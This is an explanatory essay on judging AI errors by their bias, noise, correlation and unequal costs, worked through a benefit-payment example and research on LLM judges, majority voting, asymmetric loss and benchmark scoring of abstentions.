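# Error symmetry and error size in judging which AI mistakes are acceptable

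## Bias, noise and total error

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that estimate, predict or classify will sometimes be wrong, and their errors have both a size and a direction. A system can be right on average while its individual answers vary widely, or it can give tightly grouped answers that all err in the same direction. People deciding whether a system is good enough usually apply one of two standards, either that the errors should balance or that they should be small. The two standards often agree, but when they conflict, the choice between them affects benefit payments, medical care, loans and the training of new AI models on imperfect scores.

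Suppose two systems estimate the monthly benefit a household should receive. System A has an average error of $0 and a standard deviation of $40 (the standard deviation measures how far errors typically lie from their average). System B underpays by $20 on average, with a standard deviation of $10. Which system's mistakes are more acceptable?

An error here is the estimate minus the correct amount, so underpayments are negative. *Bias* is the average error over many cases, which is $0 for A and −$20 for B. The term does not imply prejudice here. *Noise* is the scatter of the errors around that average, measured by the standard deviation or its square, the variance. A's errors are symmetric, falling equally above and below the correct amount, so they average zero. B's are one-directional, since nearly all of them are underpayments. If both sets of errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve,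 A underpays half of the households and B underpays about 98% of them. But A leaves roughly 11% of households short by more than $50 a month, compared with about one in 740 for B.

In yes-or-no decisions, a false positive occurs when the system accepts or flags something it should have left out, such as a household that does not qualify for the benefit. A false negative occurs when the system rejects or misses something it should have accepted or flagged, such as a household that does qualify.

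To compare A and B on size, statisticians usually square each error and take the average. Write e for the error in one case and b for the bias. Then e = b + (e − b), which is the bias plus whatever is peculiar to that case, and squaring both sides gives

e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)².

Now average over all cases. The first term is a constant. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always average to zero. The average of the last term is the variance. So

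mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Total error, bias squared plus noise squared, is 0² + 40² = 1,600 for A and 20² + 10² = 500 for B. B has the smaller total error, even though A's errors are more symmetric.

B has a further advantage if the agency discovers the bias, because adding $20 to every payment removes it and lowers B's mean squared error to 100. No constant adjustment improves A. One good reason to distrust a record of errors that all fall on one side is therefore that a simple correction may be available. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treats erring in both directions as something to aim for, but also lists exceptions. Suppose a cyclist can choose only from locks at £5, £20 and £50, and feels sure that the cheapest is too weak. Buying the £20 lock is then reasonable, even though it could only be wrong by also being too weak. A track record can also be too short to show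 errors on both sides. Even with system A, which is perfectly symmetric, four households in a row will all see errors in the same direction one time in eight.

Whether B comes closer than A depends on how the agency measures closeness. B still wins on the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, with about $20 against A's $32. But if the agency counts only payments within $5 of the correct figure, A wins, with about 10% of households against B's 6%. Collins explains why in *Noise*, a teaching chapter on human decisions: a biased system with little noise is always wrong, but a lot of noise will occasionally make it right by chance. Doubling B's standard deviation to $20 would double its share of payments within $5 to about 12%, but raise its mean squared error from 500 to 800. If the agency accepts errors larger than about $14, B also has a larger share of acceptable payments than A.

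### Four meanings of symmetry

"Balanced errors" can refer to at least four different properties, and a system may have one without the others.

Of these criteria, zero average error guarantees the least about individual cases. For example, if a system underpays nine households by $10 each and overpays a tenth household by $90, its average error is zero even though nine of the ten households received too little.

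Requiring errors to be symmetric around zero rules that case out, because overpayments of any given size must then be as common as underpayments of the same size. Errors that are symmetric around zero also average to zero, provided they have an average, but the ten households show that errors can average to zero without being symmetric. Symmetry around some other value is not enough. System B's bell curve is perfectly symmetric around −$20, so it still underpays households by $20 on average.

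An estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount can still lead to unequal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Suppose a household qualifies if its income is below a limit. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 earn $10 less than the limit and 100 earn $10 more. A system reads each income as $20 too high or $20 too low, with equal chances. The agency can then expect to wrongly reject about 450 of the 900 who qualify and wrongly accept about 50 of the 100 who don't. There are more false negatives because most applicants earn less than the limit.

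Equal counts can also be a poor guide to quality. Arnold Kling, reviewing a book on noise for Econlib, describes a lender that approves the right proportion of applicants but accepts some bad ones and refuses some good ones. The same would be true of the benefit office's system if it wrongly refused 30 of the 900 qualifying households and wrongly approved 30 of the other 100. It would approve exactly 900 households while making 60 mistakes.

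Most arguments about fairness concern equal error rates between groups. Suppose those 1,000 applicants come from two districts, north and south, each with 450 households that qualify and 50 that do not. If all 30 wrongful refusals fall in the south and all 30 wrongful approvals in the north, the counts balance overall, but the system turns away 6.7% of qualifying households in the south and none in the north. A system can also treat the districts identically while its errors are unbalanced. If it refuses 10% of qualifying households in both districts and never approves a household that does not qualify, it makes 90 false negatives and no false positives.

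### One-directional, systematic and correlated errors

In ordinary speech, people tend to confuse three descriptions of error, partly because a single fault, such as a miscalibrated scale, can fit all three.

One-directional errors fall wholly or mostly on one side of the truth, but they can be otherwise unpredictable. For example, a system that reduces every payment by a random amount between $0 and $40 makes errors only by underpaying, but no fact about a household predicts how much it will lose.

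Systematic errors depend on a feature of the case and recur whenever that feature does. Suppose a system overpays every tenant by $30 and underpays every homeowner by $30, and the two groups are equally large. Its average error is zero, but running it again would produce the same error for each person.

Correlated errors move together across cases. If a system takes its housing costs from a regional price index that is by chance too high in some months and too low in others, all households in the region have errors in the same direction in any one month. Over several years the overpayments and underpayments may balance, and the agency cannot predict the direction of a household's next error from whether it rents or owns.

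The formula for mean squared error captures only part of this. For the tenants and homeowners, it gives a bias of zero and a variance of 900, so it counts a perfectly predictable mistake as noise. This classification matters for the best-known argument about bias and noise.

### The argument for taking noise as seriously as bias

People have long tended not to worry about symmetric errors. In *Misbehaving*, Richard Thaler described how economists once excused the imperfections of their models by saying that random errors were harmless because "the errors cancel each other out." *Noise*, a critical blog review of the 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, quotes the passage. In the book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attack this complacency.

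*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the introduction to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, describes two teams at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster tightly away from the bullseye, and the other's scatter widely around it. People can easily imagine a cause for the cluster, such as a bent gunsight, but not for the scatter. Kahneman and his coauthors think this is partly why people neglect scatter.

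In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise,’* Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) cite evidence from professionals who judged the same cases independently. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. In their own 2015 study of 48 insurance underwriters, executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same risk, but the typical gap was 55% of the pair's average premium. They argue that an insurer that overprices one policy and underprices another by the same amount has made two mistakes, even though the errors cancel out in the average. Vasant Dhar similarly argues in the Los Angeles Review of Books that if two people both deserve five years in prison, sentences of three and seven years are both unjust, even though their average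 is right.

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the error formula is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it gives noise the same weight as bias. He suspected that noise does more damage in many situations. Sibony, interviewed by Social Science Bites (2021), called the two "mathematically equivalent" in their effect on error. The book concludes, in a passage quoted in Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023), that cutting noise improves accuracy as much as cutting bias by the same amount, so organisations should give both the same high priority.

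A bias of $20 with no noise and a noise of $20 with no bias both give a mean squared error of 400. But equal cuts to bias and noise have equal effects only if the cuts are measured in squared dollars, or if bias and noise start out equal. System B has a bias of $20 and a noise of $10. Taking $5 off the bias lowers its mean squared error by 175, while taking $5 off the noise lowers it by 75. The equation therefore supports working on the larger component, unless the smaller one is much easier to fix. The larger component is noise for system A and bias for system B.

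A more basic complaint is that the book's definition of noise includes consistent differences between judges. The book counts *level noise*, the difference between generally harsh and generally lenient judges, and *stable pattern noise*, a judge's lasting tendency to treat some types of case more harshly than colleagues do. Psychologists in an older research tradition would call the latter a judgment policy. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, object that such policies reflect a judge's goals, values, training and experience, and often mark honest differences of opinion. They would separate the consistent part of judgment from the inconsistent part, the variation that no feature of the case explains. In reply, Kahneman (2022) conceded that professionals should draw these distinctions, but said that a general-interest book had no room for them. The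 blog review that quotes Thaler makes the related point that scatter is no longer random once someone can explain it.

The critics are right on this point, and it matters because two systems with the same bias and variance can need quite different repairs. The variance of 900 in the system that favours tenants is "noise" by the book's arithmetic, but the system's designers could remove all of it by correcting one feature. System A's variance of 1,600 may not be removable in this way.

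In *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, the statistician Andrew Gelman is convinced by Sood's argument that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of an often weak literature. This criticism does not affect the equation, which is algebra, but it is a reason for caution about the proposed remedies, including the "noise audits" in which an organisation gives the same case to several employees.

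### What the error equation assumes

The algebra doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or to be independent of one another. The middle term is zero for any list of numbers, including the nine small underpayments and one large overpayment above, where the bias is zero and the variance is 900.

The equation needs a true value to measure errors against. A benefit office has one, at least in principle, because the law fixes what each household should get. A true value is harder to define for criminal sentences. The economist Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, argues that there is no right answer to how long a criminal should spend in prison, since judges may legitimately give different weight to deterrence, retribution and reform. Hai-Jew reports that the book accepts a similar limit, saying that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, for which a true value is hard to define.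 Yet judges feature prominently in the book's examples.

Treating mean squared error as the measure of how bad the mistakes are is a larger assumption. A *loss function* is a rule that assigns a penalty to each possible error, and squaring is only one choice. Kay complains that the mean is the best summary of noisy judgments only because of a choice to define error by squares. He has a point. If three officials put the same payment at $400, $400 and $520, the mean, $440, has the smallest total squared distance from their figures, but $400 has the smallest total distance when the distances aren't squared.

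Squaring also makes an error twice as large count four times as much, and it discards the sign, so an underpayment of $20 and an overpayment of $20 both contribute 400. The loss of the sign is the most serious problem with using the equation as a test of acceptable mistakes. A family that cannot pay its rent and a treasury that is $20 poorer have not suffered the same harm, and an agency that thinks underpayment worse needs a loss function that gives it more weight. Ranking B above A, by 500 to 1,600, assumes that direction does not matter.

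Error can sometimes be split into bias and noise even when the loss function penalizes one direction more than the other. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) extends the split to a family of loss functions, each of which measures the gap between a convex curve and a straight line touching it. The family includes squared error and also the loss t·ln(t/x) − t + x, where t is the true value and x is the estimate. If the true value is $100, this loss is 2.31 for an estimate of $80 and 1.77 for an estimate of $120, so it penalizes the underestimate more. Using it changes the meaning of "bias", because the bias term becomes the loss for a central estimate, here the geometric mean of the estimates, instead of the square of the average error.

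Many natural loss functions cannot be split cleanly into a bias term and a noise term. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that among continuous loss functions that are zero only for a perfect answer, the split works only for Pfau's family and for versions of it produced by an invertible change of variables. Absolute dollar error and hit-or-miss scoring do not qualify. Up to such a change of variables, squared error is the only loss function with a clean split that stays the same when the estimate and the truth are swapped. So an agency that cares about the share of households it pays correctly, or about the average size of its errors in dollars, cannot in general calculate its loss by adding a bias term to a noise term, and has to look at the whole distribution of errors.

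## Repeated decisions: when errors cancel and when they add up

System B did better on a single payment, but a benefit office pays the same household every month, and repeated payments favour system A. The main argument for symmetric errors assumes that the system makes many decisions, that its errors are independent of one another, and that the total is what matters. If all three assumptions hold, overpayments and underpayments largely offset each other, while errors in one direction add up.

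### Totals over many decisions

As before, each error is the bias b plus a deviation peculiar to that decision, here with standard deviation s. Over n decisions the total error is nb plus the sum of the n deviations. Squaring it gives n²b² from the bias. The product of the bias and the deviations averages zero, as it did for a single payment. The squared sum of deviations contains n squares, each averaging s², and products of two different deviations, which average zero if the errors are independent. So

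expected squared error of the total = n²b² + ns².

An unbiased system with standard deviation σ has only the noise term, nσ². That comes to 1,600n for A, against 400n² + 100n for B. The square roots of these figures give the typical size of the error in the total:

| Months | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $22 |
| 3 | $69 | $62 |
| 4 | $80 | $82 |
| 12 | $139 | $242 |

B is better for up to three months, and A is better from the fourth. The break-even point is (σ² − s²)/b², here 1,500/400 or 3.75 months. It depends heavily on the bias. If B underpaid by $5 instead of $20, A would be better only after 60 months. With normally distributed errors, A leaves about 7% of households short by more than $200 over a year, and B about 88%. B is clearly worse over a year, but if the agency corrected B's bias, B would be better over any number of months.

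### How far errors are independent

Suppose instead that any two of A's errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together. Each product of two deviations now averages ρσ² instead of zero, and the variance of the average error becomes

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As n grows, the first part vanishes and the second tends to ρσ², which repetition does not remove. If B's own noise is independent, the mean square of its average error tends to b², or 400. A loses its long-run advantage once ρ exceeds 0.25, because 1,600ρ is then greater than 400. Over a single year, a correlation of about 0.19 is enough to remove A's advantage.

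Small correlations matter even more to an agency whose budget covers many households. If A pays 10,000 households and its errors are independent, the month's budget is typically off by $4,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, perhaps because every payment relies on the same regional price index, the budget is typically off by about $127,000.

The same formula applies when several systems estimate one case and someone averages their answers. The result can be expressed as an effective number of independent estimates, which is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) for k estimates and never exceeds 1/ρ. Averaging four independent estimates from systems like A would give a mean squared error of 400, lower than the 500 of a single estimate from B. This gain depends on whether AI models can make independent errors.

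Running one model repeatedly supplies very few independent ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined language models that rated each answer as right or wrong ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

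Averaging estimates from different models reduces error more than averaging repeated estimates from one model, but not enough to make A as accurate as B. The closest match to the benefit example is *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which measured errors in rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and about 0.59 between two answers from different models. A few questions with extreme answers can inflate such figures. Limiting their influence lowered the correlation between models' average errors from 0.83 to about 0.65, which is still high. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging estimates from any number of A-like models could not bring the mean squared error below 944, nearly twice that of one estimate from B.

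Most of the other evidence comes from language models judging text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, a larger panel would have been equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one would be expected. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time.

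The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. This suggests that the result wasn't just due to ambiguous sentences, where a model's "error" could be reasonable disagreement with the crowd. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting across four datasets.

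Kohli's panel included some fairly old models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones seem to share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on picking the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. This fits an earlier result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate pairs did so more often.

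*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Peng and colleagues had models check whether long research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding, which they take as a sign that each model has its own failings. This probably overstates how independent the errors are. If overlap means the cases both models got wrong as a share of those either got wrong, two independent judges with error rates of 8%, roughly the level on the reports, would overlap by only about 4%.

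Picking models for their independence can also backfire. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number of judges rose to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok trio. (On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.) The arithmetic for two judges helps explain this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept the same false claim as

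p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their individual rates of accepting false claims. If both rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.36, they make the same mistake on 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% brings it down to 6.8%. In their experiments, pairing models from different families instead of the same one did lower the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, they rose slightly. For people who rely on one model to check another, including in safety research, a more accurate checker may be worth more than a more unusual one.

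### When the total is not what matters

The remaining premise is that only the total matters, which suits a treasury. If errors are independent across 10,000 households, A's monthly budget is typically off by about $4,000, or 40 cents per household, while B's is $200,000 too low. But each household's payment under A is still typically off by $40, and overpaying one household does not help another that is underpaid.

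If the agency instead squares the error of each payment and adds up the results, the total is n(b² + s²) for B and nσ² for A. Over a year, that comes to 6,000 for B and 19,200 for A. Both totals are proportional to n, so B's stays lower however many payments the agency makes. Repetition favours A only when a surplus in one payment can make up for a shortfall in another.

Errors can sometimes cancel for a single household. A family with savings may be able to treat twelve payments as one annual sum, and A then serves it better. But a family that is evicted in March gains little from an overpayment in April. The errors also have to be independent within the household, which a zero average across all households does not guarantee. In the system that overpaid tenants by $30 a month and underpaid homeowners by $30, the agency's overpayments and underpayments cancel, but every homeowner is $360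 short after a year, which also raises a question of fairness.

Applying to many firms could also, in principle, protect a job applicant from one firm's mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects cannot count on the next firm's model to rank them higher.

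### When voting makes answers worse

Combining independent runs can make yes-or-no answers less accurate, whereas averaging numbers at worst leaves a bias in place. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote of three independent runs is right 35% of the time, a vote of eleven 25%, and a vote of 101 about 2%. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely to win, and here that answer is wrong. If the model were right 60% of the time, a vote of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives general bounds for both cases and traces the 50% threshold to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions.

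The 40% has to refer to repeated answers to the same question, because an average over different questions can mislead. If a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 40% of the time on the rest, a single run is right 65% of the time overall. That is well above one half, yet a vote of 101 runs is right only about 51% of the time.

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, explained why noise has such a different effect in classification. Many classifiers estimate a probability and answer "yes" if it exceeds one half. Their error rate then depends on which side of one half the average estimate falls on and how far the estimates scatter around it. Say a household has a 90% chance of qualifying and the system's estimates average 60%. The bias is large, 30 percentage points, but the average is on the correct side. If the estimates are normally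 distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the system gives the wrong answer (the less likely one) 16% of the time, and halving the noise cuts this to about 2%. Now take a household with a 55% chance and an average estimate of 45%, with the same noise. The bias is only 10 points, but it puts the average on the wrong side, so the system gives the wrong answer 69% of the time, and halving the noise raises this to 84%.

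*Bias–variance analysis of Support Vector Machines* (Valentini and Dietterich, 2004) describes a related analysis that Domingos published in 2000. Domingos defines bias separately for each case, not as the average error used so far. Bias is 0 if the model's most frequent answer to a case is right and 1 if it is wrong, and variance is the share of runs that give a different answer from the most frequent one. Except where the truth is uncertain, the error rate is bias plus variance when the most frequent answer is right, and bias minus variance when it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0, a variance of 0.4 and an error rate of 0.4. One that is right 40% of the time has the same variance but a bias of 1, so its error rate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Voting removes the variance in both cases, which moves the first error rate towards 0 and the second towards 1.

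Peng and colleagues observed this when they had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge each coding requirement nine times. It was usually wrong on a fifth of the requirements, and its accuracy on those fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed, because they used the same nine runs to pick out those requirements, but the model's overall score also fell by 3.6 points with nine votes. The other five models they tested on coding gained 0.6 to 4.0 points, so voting usually helped a little.

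When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across the other options, but wrong votes often go to the same option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The problem also seems worse on harder questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty automatic graders, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions, and on 73% of those from AIME 2024, a harder competition.

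We can't tell which of these situations a model is in from its average variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which applies Domingos's method to language models, points out that bias and variance cannot be averaged separately over a set of questions, because variance adds to the error on some questions and subtracts from it on others. Two models with the same average variance can therefore respond to voting in opposite ways, and we need to test them on questions with known answers to tell them apart.

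## Unequal costs: when erring in one direction is right

Every comparison so far has treated an underpayment and an overpayment of the same size as equally bad. Suppose the agency decides instead that a dollar of underpayment does as much harm as five dollars of overpayment, and call that five the *cost ratio*. (In yes-or-no decisions, the cost ratio is how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive.)

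If errors are normally distributed, A's underpayments and overpayments each average $16 across all payments. Its cost is therefore 5 × 16 + 16, or about $96 per payment. B's underpayments average about $20 and its overpayments less than 10 cents, so it costs a little over $100 per payment. A is now slightly better, even though B's mean squared error is less than a third of A's. The two systems cost the same at a cost ratio of about 3.85, and B is cheaper at lower ratios.

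B loses here because of the direction of its bias. A version of B that overpaid by $20 on average, with the same noise, would cost only a little over $20 per payment. It would fail any test of balance, since about 98% of its errors would be overpayments, but it would still be by far the best of the three.

### How the loss function picks the estimate

Three officials put the payment at $400, $400 and $520. If each figure is equally likely to be right, the best single payment is, as before, the mean ($440) under squared loss and the median ($400) under absolute loss.

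The median is best under absolute loss because raising the payment, x, by a dollar adds a dollar to the loss if the true amount is lower and subtracts a dollar if it is higher. Raising x therefore reduces the expected loss until the true amount is as likely to be below x as above it.

*Pinball loss* charges r dollars for each dollar of underpayment and one dollar for each dollar of overpayment. Raising the payment by a dollar now saves r dollars if the true amount is higher. The gains and losses balance when

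r × P(truth above x) = P(truth below x),

which puts x at the r/(1 + r) quantile, the value that the truth stays below with probability r/(1 + r). For a cost ratio of 5, this is the five-sixths quantile, and the best of the officials' figures is $520. Paying $520 costs $80 on average, against $160 for the mean and $200 for the median.

For a normal distribution, the five-sixths quantile lies 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. If the agency can adjust its systems, it should raise A's payments by about $39 and B's by about $30, of which $20 removes the bias and $10 is a safety margin. With the best adjustment, the cost is about 1.5 times the standard deviation regardless of the original bias, or about $60 per payment for A and $15 for B. A bias that the agency knows about and can correct therefore matters less than noise, even when the two directions of error have very different costs.

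### Why the margin should vary

Pinball loss makes every dollar of underpayment equally bad. The first few dollars may do little damage and later ones much more, and *linex* loss, which Hal Varian introduced in 1974 in a study of property valuation, allows for this. If y is the true amount and x the estimate, the loss is proportional to

exp(a(y − x)) − a(y − x) − 1.

When a is positive, the loss grows exponentially for large underestimates and roughly linearly for large overestimates. With a = 0.05 per dollar, underpaying by $20 is about twice as bad as overpaying by $20, but underpaying by $100 is about 36 times as bad as overpaying by $100.

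To find the best estimate, average the loss over the possible values of y and set the derivative with respect to x to zero. This requires the average of exp(a(y − x)) to equal 1. If y is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(ay) is exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), so

exp(aμ + a²σ²/2 − ax) = 1.

The exponent must be zero, which gives

x = μ + aσ²/2.

With a = 0.05, the agency should add $2.50 to its estimate if the standard deviation is $10, and $40 if it is $40.

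Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) proved a more general result in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. For any loss that depends only on the forecast error, if the outcome is normally distributed given what the forecaster knows, the best forecast is the mean plus an adjustment that depends on the loss function and the current variance. Without normality, the adjustment can also depend on other features of the distribution, such as its skew. When the costs are unequal, the best forecast is generally biased, and the right amount of bias changes with the uncertainty.

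A fixed safety margin can therefore do harm. Suppose half the households have steady wages, so the agency's estimates have a standard deviation of $10, and half have irregular earnings, with a standard deviation of $40. The estimates are unbiased and the cost ratio is 5. An agency that calculates one margin from the pooled variance will add about $28 to every payment. For the irregular earners, this margin costs about $62, close to the minimum of $60. For the steady earners, it costs about $28, more than the $24 from adding nothing and nearly twice the $15 from adding the right margin. Christoffersen and Diebold found the same pattern for linex loss, where the plain mean beats a forecast with a fixed adjustment when uncertainty is low enough.

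Economic forecasters may already shade their forecasts in this way. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied 108 participants in a long-running survey of US professional forecasters. Of these, 90 underpredicted growth in nominal output on average. A standard test that assumes squared loss rejected unbiased forecasting for 29 forecasters, where chance would produce about five rejections. Once Elliott and colleagues allowed for unequal costs, most of their tests rejected rationality about as often as chance would, or less. The required asymmetry was modest, typically treating an overprediction as one and a half times as bad as an underprediction.

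People could use this explanation to excuse too much, because some cost ratio will fit almost any constant bias. Elliott and colleagues guard against this by requiring a single ratio to account for several patterns in a forecaster's errors, though they warn that such tests are weak with so few forecasts per person. An agency could ask the same of a vendor who calls a biased system cautious. System B underpays about 98% of households. Under pinball loss, that rate would be right only if a dollar of overpayment were about 43 times as bad as a dollar of underpayment, a ratio few benefit agencies would defend.

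### The threshold for yes-or-no decisions

Now suppose the agency has to approve or refuse a household that qualifies with probability p. Count a wrongful approval as a cost of 1 and a wrongful refusal as a cost of r, with no cost for a correct decision. Approving has an expected cost of 1 − p, and refusing has an expected cost of rp. Approval is better when 1 − p < rp, or

p > 1/(1 + r).

With a cost ratio of 5, the agency should approve any household with more than a one-in-six chance of qualifying. Suppose 100 households each have a 20% chance. Approving them all leads to about 80 wrongful approvals, at a cost of 80, while refusing them all leads to about 20 wrongful refusals, at a cost of 100. Approving them all is therefore the better policy, even though it is wrong for about 80% of these households and all its mistakes are false positives. Someone who judged the agency by its error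 count, or by whether its false positives and false negatives balanced, would tell it to do the opposite.

The one-sixth is the same as in the payment example, where the best margin left a one-in-six chance of underpaying. The numbers match because each extra dollar of payment is in effect a small yes-or-no decision.

### Caution in beliefs and caution in actions

The threshold rule builds caution into the decision, so the probability p must be unbiased. Approving a household with a 20% chance of qualifying doesn't change that chance. If the system's designers have already built caution into p, applying the rule counts it twice.

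One common way to do this is to give qualifying households five times the weight of others when training a classifier. A model that minimizes the usual logarithmic loss on the weighted data learns odds, p/(1 − p), that are five times too high. If a household's true probability is 5%, the model raises its odds from 1 to 19 to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%, and an agency that applies the one-sixth threshold will approve it. Approving 100 such households would produce about 95 wrongful approvals. Refusing them would produce about five wrongful refusals, equivalent to 25 wrongful approvals. Using the cost ratio twice has lowered the true threshold from one in six to one in 26, as if a wrongful refusal were 25 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

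The same thing can happen with payments if the analysts who run system A add the $39 margin to their estimates, and a payments office that assumes those estimates are unbiased adds another $39. Each group acts sensibly given what it believes about the other, but the cost rises from about $60 to about $80 per payment.

In principle, the caution can go into either the forecast or the decision. Christoffersen and Diebold point to economic models in which people forecast with deliberately distorted probabilities, act as though the forecasts were certain, and still make the right decisions. But an agency usually has more than one use for a forecast. The budget office needs the average payment, the caseworker needs the five-sixths quantile, and another office may have a different cost ratio. All of them can work from an undistorted probability distribution, while a padded estimate suits at most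 one of them. An unbiased average isn't enough to set the margin, because the size of the margin depends on the spread. Staff can also check undistorted probabilities against outcomes, since about 20% of the households given a 20% chance of qualifying should turn out to qualify.

### When harm grows faster than the error

Even if an agency treats overpayments and underpayments alike, errors of the same size can do unequal harm. Suppose the correct benefit leaves a household $60 short of its essential costs, and harm grows with the square of the shortfall. The harm at the correct payment is then 60² = 3,600. Overpaying by $40 reduces it by 3,200, to 400, while underpaying by $40 increases it by 6,400, to 10,000. If the two errors are equally likely, the average shortfall remains $60, but the average harm rises from 3,600 to 5,200.

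This is an instance of *Jensen's inequality*. If h is a convex function, meaning that its slope never decreases, then for any uncertain quantity X

average of h(X) ≥ h(average of X).

For two equally likely values, the inequality means that the midpoint of a line joining two points on the curve lies on or above the curve. When harm is convex, therefore, an error that averages to zero cannot reduce the average harm, and it raises it whenever the curve bends between the possible values. In the squared example, the increase equals the variance of the error, 1,600.

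Bias also hurts this household. If any surplus counts as harmless, its average harm is about 5,200 under A and 6,500 under B, because B's bias deepens an existing shortfall, and each further dollar of shortfall hurts more than the last. The version of B that overpays by $20 reduces the harm to 1,700. Both versions of B have the same mean squared error, which is much lower than A's.

Some kinds of harm grow more slowly than the error, or stop growing, and noise can then help. If a landlord evicts for any shortfall, a household that would be $60 short with the correct payment will certainly lose its home. Under A, it has about a 7% chance of an overpayment large enough to prevent the eviction. So an agency needs to know roughly how harm grows around a household's actual financial position before it can say whether noise is dangerous.

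### Scoring guesses and abstentions

When a language model is unsure of a fact, it can guess or say that it does not know. Most tests encourage it to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that this scoring is one reason models still produce confident falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, after training meant to remove them.

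Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability q expects q − L(1 − q) points from answering, so it should answer when

q > L/(1 + L).

This is the earlier threshold with a cost ratio of 1/L, because abstaining gives up the one point a correct answer would have earned. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

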